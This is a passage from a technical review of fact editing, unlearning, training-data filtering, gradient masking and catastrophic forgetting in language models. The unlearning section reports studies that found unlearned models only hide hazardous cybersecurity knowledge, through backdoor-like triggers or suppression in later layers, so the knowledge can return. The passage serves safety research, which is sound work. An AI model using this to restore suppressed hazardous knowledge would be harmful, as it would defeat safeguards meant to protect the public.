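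The scores also miss some kinds of damage. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from edited models and found ROME's texts more consistent with the new fact than those from limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent. The automatic measure of fluency had not detected this difference.

### The best place to edit

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where models store facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this fact by fact, tracing 652 facts that GPT-J knew and then using ROME to edit each one at several layers. If an edit works by rewriting the stored fact, it should work best at the layers where tracing finds that fact.

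Tracing a fact to a layer did not predict that editing that layer would work better. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

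Part of the reason may be that ROME worked nearly everywhere. At every layer except the last, it achieved more than 96% of the largest possible rise in the new answer's probability, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for generalisation and locality, and when the researchers tried to erase or strengthen facts instead of replacing them. Across all the variants in their main comparison, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in success.

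Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. They tested only short factual prompts, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. If they are right, a clean edit doesn't show that the model stored the fact in a separate place, because the edit may have left the original unchanged. This matters even more when the goal is to remove a whole area of knowledge, since the knowledge could still be in the model.

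Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which fits the idea that a fact has several routes to the output. These neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so knowledge can be spread across many neurons without being mixed with unrelated knowledge.

Some of the mixing that researchers find after a ROME edit comes from the edit itself. Even if every neuron had a single function beforehand, ROME would mix them, because its formula adds a multiple of one vector to the output of every neuron for which *u* isn't zero. After the Curie edit, a neuron that previously contributed only "radiation" might also contribute a little "medicine" whenever it fires, whatever the subject.

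### Related facts that stay behind

An edit can also spread too little. If Curie had been a physician, many other facts about his life would have to change, and a good edit should make these further changes, called ripple effects. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Cohen and others in which editing left models with an incoherent picture of the world.

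One reason an edit can miss related facts is that a model may store each direction of a fact separately. Meng and colleagues note that GPT does this with "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so an editor has to change both. This separate storage resembles fracture more than entanglement. In a more unified network, an edit would carry over to more related facts, but a mistaken edit would also spread further.

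Researchers also have no agreed standard for how far an edit *should* spread. Nishi and colleagues give the example of changing the winner of basketball's 1998 most valuable player award from Michael Jordan to Reggie Miller. It is unclear whether this edit should also imply that Miller played for Jordan's team, or that Jordan's team missed the finals. Anyone designing a test of ripple effects has to assume answers to such questions, so whether some results count as failures may be a matter of opinion.

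The decline after many edits is much less ambiguous. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports that applying ROME or MEMIT repeatedly to the same model makes it unusable after dozens or hundreds of edits. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) describes the gradual loss of unrelated knowledge and general language ability as a recurring finding. ROME's high locality scores don't contradict this, since each came from a model with only one edit.

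### How overlapping keys add up

Hu and colleagues explain the decline by extending ROME's formula to a series of edits. After *n* edits, the layer's output for some other key has shifted by

Σ *p*ᵢ*e*ᵢ

where *e*ᵢ is the change in value that the *i*-th edit required and *p*ᵢ is the same scaling factor as before, now for the *i*-th edited key. Rewriting *p* shows that it measures how much the two keys overlap after a transformation called whitening, which rescales the space of keys so that they vary equally in every direction. If all the keys were at right angles in that space, *p* would always be zero and nobody would lose anything by editing. Hu and colleagues therefore call superposition the fundamental reason that long series of edits fail.

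How fast the damage grows depends on whether the shifts cancel. If each edit changes its own value by 1 and has an overlap of 0.01, positive or negative, with the key of some unrelated fact, then after 1,000 edits the unrelated value has moved by about 0.3 if the shifts point in random directions, but by 10 if they all point the same way. Hu and colleagues argue that interference accumulates in proportion to the number of edits, as in the second case, but they also found that overlaps average about zero, which makes at least some cancellation likely. A few large overlaps could explain why a model breaks after a few dozen edits, which small random ones can't easily do, and the distribution they measured does have long tails.

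One study measured the overlaps among 128 facts in 11 models and found overlaps at every layer of every model. Contrary to the claim that entanglement increases with scale, the overlaps tended to weaken as models grew within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, which the study compared at two or three sizes each. This fits the theory that interference between any two directions falls as a network gets wider.

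However, Hu and colleagues measured this trend with kurtosis, which is an odd choice. Kurtosis is high when most values lie close to the average and a few lie far from it. It doesn't depend on the size of the values, so halving every overlap would leave it unchanged, and a few more extreme overlaps could raise it. Their plots for the first layer do show overlaps gathering more tightly around zero in larger models, which supports their interpretation. But a larger model could have a smaller typical overlap and still have some very large ones, which may cause most of the harm. The comparison also covers only the keys, so it doesn't show that larger models keep working after more edits.

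Some large overlaps appeared in the first layer of several models, regardless of size. The poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky had an overlap above 0.95 in four models and of 1.00 in GPT-J. Editing that layer to change Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also had an overlap of 1.00 in GPT-J. Hu and colleagues think such pairs overlap because the model treats them as closely related knowledge.

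The overlap may show only that the first layer is a bad place to edit. An editor reads the key at the last token of the name, and both names in each pair probably end in the same token. In GPT-J, the first MLP runs alongside the first attention layer instead of after it, so its input contains no information about earlier tokens and would be the same for both names. ROME usually edits several layers later, when the model may have combined the parts of a name.

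### One edit that breaks a ring

Many facts belong to a larger structure, such as the ring in which language models often arrange the months. An explanation based on overlap leaves this structure out because it treats facts as separate key-value pairs. Nishi and colleagues asked how editing a fact affects such a ring.

They built an artificial world of 2,048 entities, arranged in three unrelated circular orders. A fact states which entity lies one to four steps away from another, clockwise or anticlockwise, in one of the orders. A two-layer transformer trained on sequences of these facts recalled 94–99% of them, depending on the order. It could also combine facts in ways that weren't in its training data, and its internal representations of the entities formed rings.

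The researchers then used ROME to replace single correct facts with false ones. They varied how far the false answer lay from the true one along the ring, and measured distortion as

‖*D*′ − *D*‖ / ‖*D*‖

where *D* is a table of the distances between the representations of all pairs of entities before the edit, *D*′ is the same table afterwards, and ‖ ‖ is the overall size of a table (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The results below are for facts from a *different* circular order, which the editing method was supposed to preserve.

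| Distance between true and false answer | Change in recall (percentage points) | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −1.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 steps | −66.7 | 20.8 |
| 3 steps | −75.5 | 25.3 |
| 4 steps | −75.4 | 27.3 |

A single edit could ruin most of what the network knew, including facts with no logical connection to the edited one. Even edits that corrected a mistake lowered recall by about 22 points on average. Among these, edits that distorted the representations more did more harm, and the distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in accuracy. Nishi and colleagues call the effect representation shattering. They consider the evidence that the distortion causes the harm compelling, but don't claim to have proved it.

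Alternatively, a more distant answer may require a larger change to the weights, which would cause both the distortion and the errors. A distortion of 27, if taken literally, means that the distances between entities grew about 27-fold. The update seems to have swamped everything else in the layer rather than slightly bending the ring, and a gentler method might have avoided this. The network also has only two layers, so changing one affects a much larger share of its knowledge than changing one layer of a language model would.

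The same pattern appears in a real model, though more mildly. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to make 36 false edits to Llama 3 8B about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after another. As the false answers went from one to three months off, the ring of months became more distorted and the model's score on a general reasoning test gradually fell. They made a series of edits because earlier studies of language models had detected damage most consistently that way. So collapse after one edit is clearly possible, but the two-layer network is a poor guide to how often it happens in large models.

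### Edits in unused directions

If overlapping keys cause the damage, an editor could restrict itself to directions that existing knowledge doesn't use. AlphaEdit, which Fang and others introduced in 2025, does this. It collects a sample of keys that it should preserve, *K*₀, and computes a matrix *P* that deletes every direction those keys occupy, so that *PK*₀ = 0. It then multiplies each update Δ by *P* before adding it to the weights:

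(*W* + Δ*P*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀

The output for every preserved key stays exactly the same, no matter how many edits follow. Within the remaining directions, AlphaEdit optimises the update to fit the new fact, disturb earlier edits as little as possible, and stay small overall. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) summarises the original results, in which adding the projection improved on MEMIT and two other methods in Llama 3, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, including after several thousand consecutive edits.

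AlphaEdit's guarantee is weaker in practice. *BetaEdit* (2026) reports that over 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit increasingly disturbed the model's original knowledge, often more than MEMIT did. The paper attributes this to the "unused" directions being only approximately unused.

That approximation is hard to avoid. A layer's keys have as many dimensions as the layer has neurons, and a model stores far more facts than that, so a large enough sample of keys will occupy every direction at least slightly. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as free if the preserved keys' use of it falls below a threshold. Suppose a preserved key extends only 0.01 along such a direction and the edited key 0.02. To change the edited fact's value by 1, the update must multiply the key's component along that direction by 50, which shifts the preserved fact's value by 0.5. Restricting edits to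 such weak directions can therefore require large updates, which may be why the leakage sometimes exceeds that of a method with no such restriction.

It is also uncertain how much of AlphaEdit's benefit comes from the projection. *FisherEdit* (2026) identifies two other possible sources, the penalty on large updates and the choice of threshold, and tries to separate their effects.

Keeping edits away from *each other* looks easier, because there are far fewer of them. *ManiEdit* (2026) describes a method that steers each new edit away from the keys of earlier ones. Over 500 sequential edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this substantially reduced interference with earlier edits, compared with the same method without the restriction. The edits were passages of ordinary text and involved 1,427 keys. Each key has 18,944 dimensions, so the edits together could occupy at most 7.5% of the available dimensions.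 The method also performed well in a test of 1,000 edits.

A wider model has longer keys and therefore more room for this kind of separation. It may be able to absorb more edits, depending on how much of the extra room its original knowledge takes up. The measurements above come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the question remains open for much larger ones.

### The representation or the method

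For a single edit to a language model, the editing method seems to matter more than the representation. The amount of damage varies greatly between editors. In GPT-J, with the same overlaps between keys, locality was 10% after fine-tuning and 79% after ROME. Nishi and colleagues believe that the fragility comes from the entangled and compressed way in which models store facts, and Hu and colleagues say much the same about superposition. They are right that an editor like ROME would do no collateral damage if every key were at right angles to the others, but most keys overlap only slightly.

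Ordinary training also suggests that a network can store a false fact alongside its other knowledge. A model trained from the start on text that described Pierre Curie as a physician would presumably be just as accurate about everything else. Training can achieve this because the other facts remain in the training data while the model learns the new one. ROME instead makes one calculation in one layer and relies on a statistical summary of everything it should preserve.

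The representation matters more over a long series of edits, as small overlaps accumulate and the nearly free directions fill up. If two subjects have identical keys at some layer, no change to that layer's second matrix can give them different values. This limit applies only to that layer. Mayakovsky and Bukovsky may be indistinguishable in GPT-J's first MLP, but they are distinguishable in later layers, and edits work at most layers.

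## Removing a whole area of knowledge

An edit to a single fact can succeed by overriding the original, which may still be in the model. That isn't enough for a developer who wants to remove all of a model's knowledge of, say, virology. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it fails on a chosen body of text, the forget set, but does as well as before on other text, the retain set. Pochinkov and Schoots had much the same goals in pruning coding neurons, but most unlearning methods train the model further instead of deleting parts of it.

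*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji et al., 2024) describes the ideal result of unlearning as the model the developer would get by retraining from scratch without the forget set, the data to be removed. That model would still have some knowledge of the removed area, since a network trained without biology articles will learn some biology from articles on farming or medicine. Retraining a large model for every removal would cost far too much, so unlearning methods try to approximate the result.

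### Two goals in one formula

A typical method trains the model to reduce

*L*ᵣ − λ*L*ᶠ

where *L*ᵣ is the loss on retain text, *L*ᶠ is the loss on forget text, and λ sets how much forgetting counts. The minus sign means that training pushes the forget loss up. Wybitul and Rudner used a version called weighted gradient ascent, which multiplies the loss on each forget token by *p*^α, where *p* is the probability that the model gives the correct token and α is a constant. With α = 1, a token that the model predicts with 90% confidence counts 90 times as much as one it predicts with 1% confidence, so training concentrates on what the model knows best.

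The forget loss has no upper limit, so training could keep making the model worse at biology indefinitely. Wybitul and Rudner stopped once the loss was slightly higher than that of a model that had never seen the biology articles. They considered any further rise damage to the model rather than removal of biology knowledge.

The same formula shows how overlap causes side effects. Let *g*ᵣ and *g*ᶠ be the gradients of the two losses, which are the directions in the space of weights that raise each loss fastest. A small training step of size η moves the weights by −η(*g*ᵣ − λ*g*ᶠ), which changes the retain loss by about

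−η|*g*ᵣ|² + ηλ(*g*ᵣ · *g*ᶠ)

The first term is the repair from training on retain text, and the second is the side effect of forgetting. The side effect is zero when the forget and retain gradients are at right angles. It grows as the gradients align, because the two sets then depend on the same weights in the same way.

Other methods try to remove knowledge without directly raising the loss on forget text. Weight divergence regularization trains on retain text while moving the weights as far as possible from their original values. This is meant to erase whatever knowledge the training on retain text doesn't preserve. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the activations at one layer towards random directions on forget text and holds them at their original values on retain text.

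In Wybitul and Rudner's experiment, the choice between these two methods mattered more than how well the model separated its knowledge. RMU did about a hundredth as much damage to retained knowledge as weight divergence regularization did. For any one method, the best-separated models reduced the damage at most about fourfold.

### Measuring the overlap

Zhao and colleagues measured overlap in image classifiers, using each image's embedding, the list of activations just before the final layer. Their entanglement score is

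(spread of the retain set + spread of the forget set) / ½(|*μ*ᵣ − *μ*|² + |*μ*ᶠ − *μ*|²)

where *μ*ᵣ and *μ*ᶠ are the mean embeddings of the two sets, *μ* is the mean of all the training images, and a set's spread is the average squared distance of its members from their own mean. If the sets are equally large, each has a spread of 1, and their means are a distance *d* apart, the score is 8/*d*². Moving the sets twice as far apart cuts it to a quarter.

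To vary the score, Zhao and colleagues sorted the training images by their distance from the overall mean and took forget sets of 3,000 images from different parts of the list. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this gave average scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. For the forget, retain and test images separately, they measured the gap in accuracy between each unlearned model and one retrained from scratch. They then subtracted each gap from 1 and multiplied the three results, so gaps of 10, 5 and 5 percentage points would give 0.81.

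All the unlearning methods tested did worse on the most entangled sets than on the least entangled ones. Methods that retrain the model on wrong labels had the largest drop, probably because training on a wrong label for one image also changes the model's predictions for retained images with similar embeddings.

This experiment left some doubt about the cause, since the three forget sets contained different images. Zhao and colleagues also found that images the model had memorised were harder to forget, so a difference in memorisation could account for part of the result. Wybitul and Rudner avoided this problem by keeping the text the same and changing the model. They concede that their training procedure may have altered other properties along with entanglement, but the two experiments agree even though they have different weaknesses.

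A high entanglement score still doesn't prove that two sets are inseparable. Suppose the forget embeddings all lie on a horizontal line, the retain embeddings all lie on a vertical one, and both sets have their mean at the origin. The score's denominator is then zero, so the score is infinite. But deleting the horizontal coordinate would erase every difference between the forget examples and leave the retain examples unchanged.

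### Neighbouring subjects suffer most

*TOFU* (2024) introduced a test in which a language model has to forget some authors from an invented set. When Llama 2 7B unlearned 5% of them with an objective like the one above, its answers also got worse on all the other test sets. The drop was largest for the remaining invented authors and smaller for real ones. The invented authors may be an unusually hard case, because their biographies are similar and share the same question-and-answer format.

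Wybitul and Rudner found the same pattern with biology. Models lost more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science than of distant subjects, partly because the unlearning methods didn't train on text from these related fields to preserve that knowledge. The better-separated models lost less of it under two of the methods, but the results for RMU were unclear.

Entanglement can also make removal easier when the connected facts all need to be removed. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) scores each fact by how strongly it connects to others. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more reliably, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After unlearning by gradient ascent, with a penalty for changing the model's other predictions, the correlation was negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, averaging −0.14 to −0.25. According to the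 paper, a well-connected fact shares weights with many others in the forget set, so the updates that target those facts also damage it.

The negative correlations are weak, and the correlation stayed positive with a second unlearning method. But they suggest that a clean removal depends on whether the connections stay within the subject or extend outside it. A subject whose facts depend heavily on one another but hardly at all on anything else would be highly entangled internally and still easy to remove.

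Choosing the targets by their meaning hasn't prevented side effects so far. A project listed by MATS, a research programme for people entering AI safety, tried to unlearn topics by intervening on several sparse autoencoder features at once. The side effects were similar to or larger than those of RMU.

### Low scores on hazardous knowledge

The usual test of unlearning for safety is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. Some unlearned models score close to 25% on its 1,987 cybersecurity questions, according to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report.

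The damage done to a model's other abilities in reaching such scores varies a great deal. RMU did little harm to retained knowledge in Wybitul and Rudner's small models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did not test another method, TAR, because it was expensive and delicate. They also cite earlier studies in which TAR made models noticeably less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

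A low score could mean that the model has lost the knowledge or only that it no longer selects the right option. To investigate this, Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of publicly available models that had unlearned the cybersecurity material with those of the original. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the four answers, instead of asking it to choose a letter. According to 新智元, 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

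The report describes two ways of hiding an answer. In some models, text about cybersecurity acts as a trigger that disrupts the model's internal computation. In others, the model seems to work out the answer in its middle layers, and later layers suppress it. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test worked the first way, which is why Shone and Dunlap compare them to backdoors (hidden responses to a particular trigger). RMU is designed to disrupt activations on text about the topic being removed, so its small side effects may have a similar explanation. Knowledge that a method has only suppressed can return.

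The remaining nine models may still have the knowledge, since it can also be hidden in ways this test would miss. The 23 models don't represent 23 independent methods, and all of them were meant to forget the same subject.

Given these findings, unlearning scores are a poor measure of entanglement. A method that blocks answers but leaves the knowledge in place doesn't have to separate that knowledge from anything else, so it can have small side effects even in a badly entangled network. Large side effects are also ambiguous, because a crude method can do damage that a better one would avoid. Arranging the separation before the model learns an area of knowledge is a fairer test of whether that area can be separate.

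### Leaving the subject out

The simplest arrangement is to remove the subject from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this for knowledge related to biological threats, using models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched each document for terms from a blocklist. It kept any document without enough of these terms, which was more than 90% of them.
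2. A small language model, trained on examples that experts had labelled, read the documents that the first stage had flagged and decided which to remove.

The second stage took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a stricter filter that used the blocklist alone and removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. The filtered models had much less of the targeted knowledge, and the researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities. The filtered models were also more than ten times as resistant to attempts to restore the knowledge as models protected after training.

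Filtering needs accurate labels, though. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that one classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are relevant. They also cite research in which the number of harmful documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If that holds for missed documents generally, a filter has to become more accurate as the training data grows, to keep the number of documents it misses from rising.

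### Choosing where a subject settles

A developer can instead train on everything but control which weights learn what. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to do this by masking gradients. When the model trains on text about a chosen subject, the mask blocks updates to most of the network, so that the model learns the subject in a region the developer has picked. Removing that region afterwards should remove the model's knowledge of the subject.

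Shilov and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, developed a variant called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and set aside one attention head out of 32 and 64 neurons out of 4,096 in every layer for biology. The training rules depended on the article:

| Text | Parts of the model that are active | Weights that training updates |
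|---|---|---|
| Articles labelled as biology | All | Only those set aside for biology |
| A random 10% of other articles | All except those set aside for biology | All except those set aside for biology |
| The remaining 90% of other articles | All | All |

The second rule trains the rest of the network to work without the biology weights, so that setting them to zero at the end does little harm. Wybitul and Rudner used this procedure to make their six models, applying it for between none and all of the training steps. They left the biology weights in place because they only wanted to vary the separation.

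After the removal, Shilov and colleagues' model did slightly worse on general topics than an ordinary model, about as if it had been trained with 5% less computation. At any given level of performance on general topics, it did worse on biology than models trained on filtered data. It also did better on medicine, chemistry and environmental science than a model trained on data with those subjects filtered out along with biology.

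Gradient masking can work better than filtering because some articles on medicine contain biology that nobody has labelled. Filtering misses those passages, so the model learns biology from them as usual. With gradient masking, the unlabelled biology mostly updates the weights that already specialise in it, an effect known as absorption.

Shilov and colleagues measured absorption by removing Spanish from models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one run, they left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After the removal, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 tokens of it, so only 0.7% of the information had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage fell consistently as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, even though the part set aside for Spanish stayed the same size and so became a smaller share of the model. The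 method weakened the model's remaining abilities more in this experiment. When 1% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the model was only about as good at English as a filtered model 80% of the way through its training.

These models are tiny by current standards, and Spanish is far easier to tell apart from English than dangerous biology is from useful biology.

### Separate modules, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters

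*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) tested larger models. Its method, GRAM, adds a module for each restricted subject, made up of a small extra MLP in every layer. Text on virology always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared core. Text on ordinary subjects updates the core, occasionally with a randomly chosen module switched on so that the core works with or without it. Switching off a module removes the model's knowledge of that subject, so one training run with four modules can provide 16 combinations of restricted subjects.

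Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on web pages, scientific papers and computer code, plus small amounts of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM's results on retained and removed subjects closely matched those of separate models trained on filtered data. GRAM took as much computation as one ordinary training run, while filtering took five runs to produce five versions. When only half the data had labels, GRAM removed subjects much more thoroughly than filtering did.

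They then repeated the comparison at seven sizes, increasing training data along with parameter count. They scored each model by the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. On removed subjects, this share fell as models grew, for both GRAM and filtering, while on retained subjects it stayed close to that of the ordinary model.

Their explanation is that small models improve on virology papers mostly by learning how English and scientific writing work, which they can learn equally well from other text. Larger models have already learned this, so more of their further improvement comes from learning virology itself. If so, subjects become *more* separable with scale, at least up to 5 billion parameters. The evidence is weakest for the largest models, which matter most for this question, because there was only one training run at each of the two largest sizes. The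 scores are also based on average loss on text, which could hide changes in a particular skill.

### Whether capability requires mixing

If developers can train networks to keep subjects separate with little loss of capability, then entanglement looks like a product of ordinary training rather than something that capability requires. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for keeping biology apart from history, and the experiments produced networks that did keep subjects apart and were nearly as capable. So, at least for these subjects and network sizes, a network can reach that level of ability without mixing its knowledge.

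How far this extends depends on how finely the network has to be divided. Separating biology took about 5% more computation, whereas the weight-sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues trained, which aim to untangle every circuit, needed 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models. Roland and colleagues tried finer divisions in a small model trained on children's stories, increasing the number of separate topics from 4 to 20. Performance on retained topics stayed close to that of an ordinary model, but removal became slightly less effective. Twenty topics is still very few compared with the number a language model learns.

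The developer also has to name the subject in advance and find text that belongs to it. This is feasible for virology but much harder for a general skill such as planning or persuasion, which a model could learn from almost any kind of text. Such skills may be the ones that a capable model has to share across subjects.

None of this helps with a model already trained in the ordinary way. Its knowledge may be badly mixed even though a different training run would have kept it separated. Premise 4 of the entanglement argument could therefore be true of existing models for reasons that have little to do with their size.

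### When the subjects themselves overlap

The main reply is that dangerous and useful knowledge overlap in content. Much of the knowledge needed to make a vaccine is also relevant to biological weapons. Roland and colleagues accept that when dangerous and useful abilities overlap substantially, "clean separation may be impossible regardless of method". Even a perfectly organised network would store the shared knowledge once, and removing it would harm both uses.

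Filtered models can be used to estimate this unavoidable loss. A filtered model never read the forget set, so it has nothing from it to disentangle. If it does worse than an ordinary model on medicine, that must be because the missing text would have taught it some medicine. Any further loss after unlearning comes from the way the original model stored its knowledge, or from the unlearning method. Suppose the loss on medical text is 3.00 for the original model, 3.04 for a filtered one and 3.15 after unlearning. Then 0.04 of the increase is due to overlapping content, and a better-organised network or a better method could in principle avoid the other 0.11.

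When Shilov and colleagues removed only the biology articles from the training data, their model got worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science, as the reply predicts. It did slightly better than the unfiltered model on general topics, because they used the saved computation to train it on other text. The unavoidable loss therefore seems to be limited to neighbouring subjects.

Removing an area of knowledge could seriously damage closely related areas. O'Brien and colleagues saw no decline in unrelated abilities, but a broad test could miss the loss of a specialised part of medicine that resembles the removed material. Overlap between areas also limits how much removal achieves. The filtered models could still use biological information in the text they were given, so they had kept a general understanding of the subject despite losing particular facts.

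It is unclear how this kind of overlap changes as models get better at reasoning. The trend up to 5 billion parameters suggests that larger models get a smaller share of their knowledge of a removed subject from other text. A much more capable model might reverse this trend by working out the missing facts from basic science. Removal would then get harder with scale even if the network stored every subject separately.

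But developers don't have to impose the loss on every user, because gradient masking and GRAM both leave them with a complete model as well as a restricted one. A hospital or vaccine laboratory could use the model that includes virology, while the public gets the restricted one.

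## Further training: forgetting and spillover

After pretraining a language model to predict text, developers usually fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions, writes better code or refuses dangerous requests. If unrelated abilities share components, training one should also disturb others that developers meant to preserve. The model might get worse at things it could already do, as McCloskey and Cohen's addition network did in 1989, or start behaving differently on subjects that the new examples never mention.

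### How one task overwrites another

A network with two weights is enough to show the mechanism. Its output is *w* · *x*, the sum of each weight times its matching input. Task A has the input (1, 0) and the correct output 1. Task B has the input (0.8, 0.6) and the correct output 0. The gradient of each task's output with respect to the weights equals its input, so the overlap between the two gradients is 0.8.

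1. Training on A sets the weights to (1, 0). A's output is now correct, but B's is 0.8.
2. Training on B moves the weights along B's gradient until B's output is 0, which happens at (0.36, −0.48).
3. A's output is now 0.36 instead of 1.

If the overlap had been 0.1, A's output would have dropped only to 0.99.

The weights (1, −1.33) solve both tasks, and training on A and B together would find them. The network forgot A because of the order of training, even though it had enough capacity for both tasks.

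Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, give the general version. While a network trains on an example from task B, its output for an example from task A changes at a rate of

*K* × (the error on B)

where *K* is the overlap between the gradients of the two outputs. In a deep network, *K* is a sum over layers, and each layer contributes the product of two similarities. One measures how alike the activations entering the layer are for the two examples. The other measures how alike the effects of the layer's output on the final answer are. If either is zero, the layer causes no interference. Two tasks can therefore use the same neurons without disturbing each other, as long as later layers use those neurons differently for each task.

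### Less interference in larger models

The best-known early evidence that larger networks forget less comes from image classifiers. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) pretrained networks of several sizes on about 14 million images. They then taught each one to recognise five kinds of object, such as aeroplanes and cats, followed by five others. While learning the second group, a network with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% in accuracy on the first, compared with less than 0.5% for one with 86.7 million parameters.

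The larger networks also represented different classes in directions closer to right angles, as expected from the two-weight example. But size reduced forgetting only in pretrained networks. Networks trained from scratch forgot about as much at every size. They also forgot more than pretrained networks, even when Ramasesh and colleagues cut the pretrained networks' fine-tuning short so that both kinds were equally accurate on the first group.

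Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, measured interference directly in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They added an artificial task to ordinary training text, in which the model had to learn an ordering of 100 randomly chosen tokens. They compared the task's gradient with the gradient from the rest of the text. In a model with 20 million parameters, the cosine similarity between the two averaged 0.10 and varied widely between batches. In a model with 1 billion parameters, it was almost exactly zero. Ordinary text therefore kept moving the smaller model's weights along the direction of the task's gradient, while the larger model could build on what it had learned from the last few examples of the task.

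Huang and colleagues explain the difference as competition for space. In their simplified model, a network of width *N* ends up keeping the *N* features with the highest utility:

utility = how often the task appears × how much the feature reduces the task's error

A feature for a rare task ranks low, so a narrow network learns it whenever an example appears, then loses it again while training on common tasks. A wide network has room for nearly all the features the common tasks need. Once it has learned them, those tasks produce little error and so hardly change the weights.

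The tasks in this simplified model share no features, so they interfere only because the model has limited room, and extra width necessarily reduces that kind of interference. The measurement in language models doesn't depend on that assumption, but it covers only one artificial task and the first-layer neurons most involved in it.

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, studied the reverse problem, in which early training interferes with later learning. They trained small image networks on randomly labeled pictures, then mostly on correctly labeled ones, and compared them with networks that had correct labels from the start. Starting with random labels permanently lowered the accuracy of narrow networks but made almost no difference to wide ones.

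Harwani and Zheng also listed the most active neurons at the end of each stage. In wider networks, fewer of the neurons most active on the random labels were also among the most active on the real task. A wide network seems to learn new material largely with different neurons. But when they counted only the very most active neurons, reuse rose again in the larger networks.

### Early data in language models

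Harwani and Zheng's language models, with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, did not show the same improvement. For the first half of training, each model trained on either English or one of four alternatives: computer code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, three quarters of the training data was English and the rest was the alternative. At all three sizes, the models that started on an alternative finished with a higher loss on English than those that started on English.

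Harwani and Zheng increased the training data along with the model size, and they argue that this left even the largest model without spare capacity. That argument is not very well supported, because training data per parameter fell from 2.9 bytes in the smallest model to 1.4 in the largest. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) puts compute-efficient training at 7 to 20 tokens per parameter, and a token is usually several bytes long, so all three models were probably far from full.

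A simpler explanation is that the models saw different amounts of English. Those that started on English spent 87.5% of their training on it, while the others spent 37.5%, so the others would tend to be worse at English even if the early data did no harm. Harwani and Zheng report that each phase was long enough for training to largely converge, which would weaken this explanation, but that is hard to reconcile with so little text per parameter. Their remedy, which replaces 30% of training steps with English throughout, reduced the gap, as expected under either explanation.

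### Fine-tuning studies in which larger models forgot more

The most widely cited evidence that forgetting worsens with scale comes from *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023). Luo, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of BLOOMZ, an open language model, on five writing tasks in a row, such as simplifying text and composing headlines. After each task, they tested the models on general knowledge (MMLU), reasoning and reading comprehension. They measured forgetting as the average percentage drop from a model's starting accuracy. On MMLU, this drop was twice as large for the largest model as for the smallest.

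| BLOOMZ model | MMLU forgetting score | MMLU accuracy, before and after | Reading accuracy, before and after | Share of above-chance reading accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 9.5% | 27.2% → 23.8% | 36.8% → 27.3% | 81% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.7% | 28.7% → 24.5% | 42.7% → 30.1% | 71% |
| 3 billion | 14.6% | 30.0% → 24.3% | 48.3% → 31.4% | 73% |
| 7.1 billion | 18.4% | 33.1% → 25.6% | 48.8% → 33.1% | 66% |

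MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The smallest model began only two points above that, and every model ended close to it. The larger models forgot more on this measure because they started with higher scores, as Luo and colleagues suggest. The reading test also has four options, but the models began further above chance on it. The last column of the table shows what share of that margin each model lost, and the largest model lost the smallest share.

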